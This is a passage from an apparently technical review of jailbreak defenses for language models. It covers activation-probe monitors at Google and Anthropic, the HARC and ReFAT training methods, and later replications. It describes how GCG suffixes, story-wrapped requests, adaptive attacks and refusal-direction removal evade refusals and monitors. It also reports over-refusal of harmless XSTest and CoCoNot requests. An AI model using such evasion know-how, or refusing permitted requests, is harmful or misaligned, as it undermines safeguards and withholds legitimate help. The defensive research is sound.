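In January 2026, Google and Anthropic both published studies of activation probes that guard their commercial models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes score every token of a prompt and differ in how they combine the scores. To test known jailbreaks, the researchers applied published methods, including GCG-style suffixes, to the same harmful requests as in the column for plain attacks. In the column for stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each attack in a narrative. All figures are percentages.

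| Detector | Missed plain attacks | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed stories | False alarms, security questions | False alarms, very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 11.4 | 0.5 |
| Probe, sum of several single-token maxima | 8.4 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 17.5 | 44.0 |
| Probe, highest average in any ten-token window | 8.6 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
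| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 0.7 |

The averaging probe missed far more attacks when they were inside a jailbreak, presumably because the added text diluted the harmful part. The two probes that take maxima missed fewer jailbreaks than plain attacks. For suffixes, this fits the argument from the causal mask, since added text can't lower a maximum over the request's tokens. But the probes may also have reacted to the jailbreak text itself. The test data did not include harmless requests with the same jailbreaks applied, which would have settled this. Taking maxima also led to false alarms, with the probe that sums single-token maxima flagging 44 percent of very long harmless prompts.

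Kramár and colleagues chose the probe with the ten-token window for further experiments. It still missed 42.5 percent of the attacks hidden in stories, which have no plain request to detect. Passing its uncertain cases, about 8 percent of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash led to fewer errors than using either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. The team reports that its findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

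Anthropic's system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads all layers of the protected model and gives a new score at each token while the model writes, so it judges the reply together with the prompt. Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin innocently. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens, s̄_t, and weighted each position's training loss by

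weight at token t = exp(s̄_t) / sum over tokens of exp(s̄)

Positions that the probe already scores as harmful get nearly all the weight. The penalty is therefore small when the probe rates the innocent beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless, but large when it confidently flags any part of a harmless exchange.

With its threshold set to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary chats, this probe missed roughly 1.4 percent of attacks in about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. Its performance almost matched that of a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe also needed far less computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for an external classifier with only 4 billion parameters. The probe and the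 external classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the external classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the exchange is flagged. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. Latent Guard's false-positive rates on ToxicChat were hundreds of times higher than that flag rate, but ToxicChat covers many more kinds of harm.

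Neither system relies on a distinction between harmfulness and refusal. Both teams trained their probes on content labels and did not try to remove refusal from the probe's input. A useful monitor must respond when the model is about to comply or is already complying. A probe that tracked only refusal would fail to do this, and testing on successful attacks would reveal the failure. Anthropic's probe can also use the harmful text in the reply, so its success is weak evidence about how the model represented the prompt. Activation probes can therefore be useful even if the disconnection account is wrong.

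### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Attackers who optimize against a detector can weaken it, so a high detection rate on existing attacks does not establish robustness. JBShield reported that no GCG-based attacks succeeded on Llama-3-8B, but adaptive attacks, which are designed with the detector in mind, succeeded up to 53.4 percent of the time. For RTV the corresponding figure was 7 percent, with 13 times the computation, but RTV's designers ran that evaluation themselves and other attackers may do better. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

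Anthropic's system has faced the most demanding test described here. Human attackers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, and no single method that made it answer all eight target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. Attackers in organized testing had also found no such method against an earlier version without probes, but experts outside the program later found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort.

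## Training that ties refusal to harmfulness

A monitor leaves the model's own behavior unchanged. If a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, developers can also try to train the model so that recognizing harm leads it to refuse. *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) introduces such a method, based on the paper's measurements of jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues had earlier developed a different method, which trains a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is missing.

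### The HARC training loss

HARC trains a small set of added weights, about 1 percent of the size of Llama-3.1-8B, and leaves the original weights fixed. Each batch contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. For every prompt, the method measures how well the activations align with the harmfulness and refusal directions, each at the token position it came from:

p_harm = cos(activation at the last message token, harmfulness direction)

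p_ref = cos(activation at the final token, refusal direction)

On a harmful prompt, the loss penalizes either cosine for falling short of a margin m, which the researchers set to 0.5. On a harmless prompt, it penalizes either cosine for rising above zero:

L_harmful = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

L_harmless = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

Researchers call this a hinge loss because each term is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other. In a made-up example, a harmful prompt has a cosine of 0.4 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal, so the loss is (0.5 − 0.4) + (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5. Training raises both cosines, and once the harmfulness cosine reaches 0.5, only the refusal term adds to the loss.

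The word "coupling" slightly overstates what this loss does. In the example, the refusal term would be 0.4 whatever the harmfulness cosine was, so nothing in the loss makes refusal depend on recognized harm. The loss trains both signals to be strong on prompts labeled harmful and weak on prompts labeled harmless. A term such as max(0, p_harm − p_ref), which adds a penalty when the refusal signal is weaker than the harmfulness signal, would tie the two together more directly. The researchers acknowledge that their coupling arises only indirectly, over many training steps.

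They apply the same hinge terms to the reply, using the average activation over its first 32 tokens and the two reply directions described earlier. They added these reply terms for attacks such as CodeAttack, which lower both signals in the prompt. However, they say the harmful training prompts are paired with refusals, so the reply terms appear to act on refusals rather than on harmful answers. If so, the model gets no training in breaking off a harmful answer.

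Two further terms train behavior directly. One rewards the model for producing the text of a refusal on harmful prompts. The other preserves normal behavior by comparing the trained model's next-word probabilities with the original model's on harmless prompts:

L_KL = average over reply tokens of [sum over words of p_original × log(p_original / p_trained)]

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It gets a weight of 10 in the total loss, and the other terms get a weight of 1.

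The researchers apply the hinge terms only in a few layers, which they choose with a score:

score = (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the prompt) × (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the reply) × |cos(harm in prompt, harm in reply)| × |cos(refusal in prompt, refusal in reply)|

A layer scores high when its harmfulness and refusal directions are far apart but each is similar in the prompt and the reply. Training starts with the two highest-scoring layers and expands to four over the first 1,000 of 4,000 steps. The researchers ended up with layers 25 to 28 of 32 on Llama-3.1-8B and 21 to 24 of 28 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Because training changes the activations, directions computed at the start go out of date. Every 200 steps, the researchers compute new directions, combine them with the old ones (30% new, 70% old), and choose the layers again.

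### What HARC achieved

The researchers tested 100 prompts from each of four attacks: PAIR, CodeAttack, DeepInception and PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and they rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. They also measured how often the models refused requests they should answer, using the XSTest and CoCoNot collections. The last column averages five tests of general ability. Each cell gives the value before and after training.

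| Model | Four attacks, mean | CodeAttack alone | XSTest refused (%) | CoCoNot refused (%) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 0.350 → 0.290 | 10.9 → 3.5 | 7.4 → 8.1 | 0.668 → 0.670 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 0.417 → 0.340 | 9.1 → 2.6 | 9.4 → 4.2 | 0.714 → 0.717 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 4.8 → 6.5 | 2.0 → 7.4 | 0.793 → 0.795 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.632 → 0.438 | 0.4 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 14.8 | 0.798 → 0.785 |

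The mean attack score fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. *HARC* calls this score an attack success rate, but it is an average rating, so a value of 0.092 could mean that 9 percent of the attacks got full answers or that 37 percent got a vague reply rated 2, with the rest refused in either case.

None of the tests used an optimized suffix. The stated threat model is black-box, meaning the attacker can send prompts but can't access the model's weights. This doesn't exclude suffixes, since Zou and colleagues showed that suffixes found on open models can work on commercial ones. The test prompts came from sets that the attacks' developers had already released, so even PAIR could not adapt its rewrites to the trained models. The researchers also did not evaluate attacks designed to defeat HARC.

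The researchers added the terms one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The attack scores below are averages over PAIR, PAP and CodeAttack.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, attacks | Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest refused (%) | Qwen-2.5-7B, attacks | Qwen-2.5-7B, XSTest refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9 | 0.631 | 9.1 |
| Refusal text only | 0.180 | 23.9 | 0.312 | 33.9 |
| Refusal text and L_KL | 0.233 | 6.5 | 0.400 | 9.6 |
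| The same, with coupling in the prompt | 0.120 | 3.9 | 0.147 | 5.7 |
| The same, with coupling in the reply | 0.113 | 7.8 | 0.217 | 10.4 |
| All terms | 0.120 | 3.5 | 0.173 | 2.6 |

Without coupling, refusal text and the L_KL term account for about 70 percent of the total improvement against attacks on Llama and about half on Qwen. Adding coupling roughly halves the remaining score. Using coupling in both the prompt and the reply gave no better protection than using it in the prompt alone, but it reduced false refusals. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

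Later training can undo some of the benefit. Preference training on pairs of safe and unsafe answers after HARC lowered the mean over the four attacks further on Llama, to 0.015, but almost doubled it on Qwen, from 0.133 to 0.260.

CodeAttack was the hardest of the four attacks to stop, and its prompts stayed close to harmless ones on both directions after training. The researchers explain that these prompts are nearly perpendicular to both directions, which leaves the coupling loss almost no gradient to work with. The formula for a cosine implies the opposite. For an activation h and a direction v,

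size of the gradient of cos(h, v) = sin(angle between h and v) / |h|

This is largest at a right angle. A likelier reason is that the training data contained few or no requests disguised as code, so the model never learned to raise either signal on them. The same concern applies to suffixes. HARC's training did not use suffixed prompts, and what the model learned from plain requests may not carry over to text optimized against it.

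### Training without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues tested optimized suffixes. Their method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), is a form of adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to refuse anyway. Finding a new suffix for every training prompt is slow. Yu and colleagues had found that several attacks shift activations roughly opposite to the refusal feature, so they made that shift directly instead of searching for suffixes.

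About half the time, ReFAT subtracts the refusal feature r from the activations of harmful requests, in roughly the last three quarters of the layers, and trains the model to refuse regardless:

h′ = h − r

Because r is the difference between the mean activations of harmful and harmless requests, removing it from the harmful requests' activations moves their mean at any one layer exactly onto the harmless mean. To refuse, the model then has to use whatever else distinguishes a harmful request. The researchers leave the activations of harmless requests unchanged and use those requests to train the model to stay helpful. They recompute r every four steps from 32 requests of each kind, and they stop removing it after training.

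ReFAT takes little extra compute because computing r requires only a few more runs of the model. It uses 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, where ordinary fine-tuning uses one of each. R2D2, an older method that runs GCG during training, uses 2,566 forward passes and six backward passes, about a thousand times ReFAT's total.

To show that the subtraction imitates a strong attack, Yu and colleagues compared the refusal feature with 99 random vectors of the same length, measuring how far each one shifted a model from refusing toward complying. Refusal features from the last few layers were close to the most damaging. This is weak evidence, because activations have thousands of dimensions and a random vector will rarely point in an important direction. The results against real attacks are better evidence. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded,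 averaged over three automated judges, and the percentage of harmless XSTest questions answered. "Plain refusal training" used the same data but never removed the feature.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten templates | Feature removed | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, plain refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 | 96.4 |
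| Llama-3-8B, ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| Mistral-7B, plain refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 | 88.4 |
| Mistral-7B, ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-7B, original | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemma-7B, plain refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 | 88.4 |
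| Gemma-7B, ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 88.7 |

Plain refusal training hardly helped against GCG, while ReFAT cut the attack's success rate by half on Llama and by roughly three quarters or more on the other two models. Since the training data was the same, the difference must come from removing the feature. On Llama, two methods that search for damaging changes to the model's internal vectors worked better than ReFAT against GCG, lowering the attack's success rate to 11.8 and 9.1 percent, but they took several times as much computation. The XSTest results may overstate ReFAT's performance somewhat, because its training data included 150 other XSTest questions.

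Some of the suffixes that still worked led the Llama model to answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues point out that they computed the refusal feature from ordinary English instructions. A suffix that makes the model switch to another language or to slang may defeat refusal through changes that subtracting this feature doesn't reproduce.

### Later tests of removal training

Attempts in 2026 to reproduce ReFAT's results have been discouraging. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained it on eight models, mainly to test it against attackers who edit a model's weights. They scored each model on its resistance to harmful requests, reply quality and knowledge, and five of the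 eight scored worse with ReFAT than with no defense. On Qwen2.5-7B, when the attacker removed the refusal direction from the weights, the harm score was 0.73 with ReFAT and 0.80 without it, a far smaller benefit than the original results suggest. These tests included no suffixes, and Brugere and colleagues were comparing ReFAT with a defense of their own. Without official code, it is also hard to tell whether the poor results come from the method or from the reimplementation.

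Coalson and Hong tested a successor, DeepRefusal, from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025). During training, DeepRefusal removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens, and it also teaches the model to refuse after the first words of a harmful answer. Coalson and Hong ran GCG afresh against every trained model, a stricter test than reusing old suffixes. GCG's success rates on five models fell from between 17.5 and 59.5 percent to between 1.5 and 11 percent. But the models also answered fewer harmless XSTest questions. The average fell from 92 to 60 percent, and Gemma-2-2B fell from 98 to 34 percent. *Beyond Surface Alignment* had reported that removing the direction too often during training makes a model refuse too much.

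Coalson and Hong propose giving the model several independent refusal directions. Their method finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it together with all those found earlier, trains the model to refuse without them, and repeats this ten times. After this training, GCG succeeded on 1 to 3 percent of requests across the five models, which still answered 80 percent of the XSTest questions on average. On Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions let only 1 percent of plain harmful requests through, compared with 97 percent when each round of training had removed only the newest direction.

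*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) suggests a simpler change, which is to vary how the refusals used in training begin. In a one-billion-parameter model, the paper links the fragility of the refusal direction to repetitive openings and finds that more varied ones can make refusal harder to remove.

### Where coupling could help and where it could hurt

ReFAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests even without its refusal direction, so it works only if something else at the later tokens still marks the request as harmful. HARC is meant to keep refusal strong wherever the model recognizes harm, so it depends on the harmfulness signal surviving the suffix. It directly addresses suffixes that only disconnect this signal from refusal. But if a suffix erases the signal before the final token, HARC can't strengthen refusal until the model starts to write a harmful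 answer.

Even then, attention has to carry the information from the last message token to the final token, and GCG suffixes work largely by drawing the template tokens' attention to themselves. HARC's loss doesn't train the model to resist this. Running GCG against a HARC-trained model would show whether refusal stays tied to harmfulness under attack.

Coupling could also make the two signals easier to suppress together. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much more closely aligned in the trained layers and the layers after them. The researchers reason that an attack would then have to suppress both signals. But when two directions nearly coincide, a single shift in the activations lowers both signals. Coalson and Hong instead seek protection in directions that an attack must suppress separately. The alignment could weaken monitors such as Latent Guard for the same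 reason. A monitor that uses only earlier layers would mostly avoid this problem, because training hardly changed the alignment there.

Linking the signals may also spread errors from one to the other. If a model wrongly represents a harmless request as harmful but still answers it, a stronger link could make it refuse. The link can also correct errors. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmless questions their models refused had low harmfulness scores, so making refusal follow harmfulness should lead a model to answer more of them. HARC's results on the two smaller models fit this prediction. XSTest refusals fell by more than two thirds, to well below the level reached with the L_KL term but no coupling.

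False refusals rose on both tests for the two larger models, which originally rarely refused harmless requests. *HARC* describes the new rates as close to the original level, but on Qwen-2.5-72B the share of CoCoNot requests refused rose more than fivefold, to 14.8 percent. Coupling may have turned false harmfulness readings into refusals, or training on refusal text may have made the models more cautious in general. The researchers did not repeat the term-by-term comparison at this size. Measuring the newly refused requests' harmfulness cosines in the original model would help to decide between these explanations, because coupling could explain only the refusals of requests whose cosines were already high.
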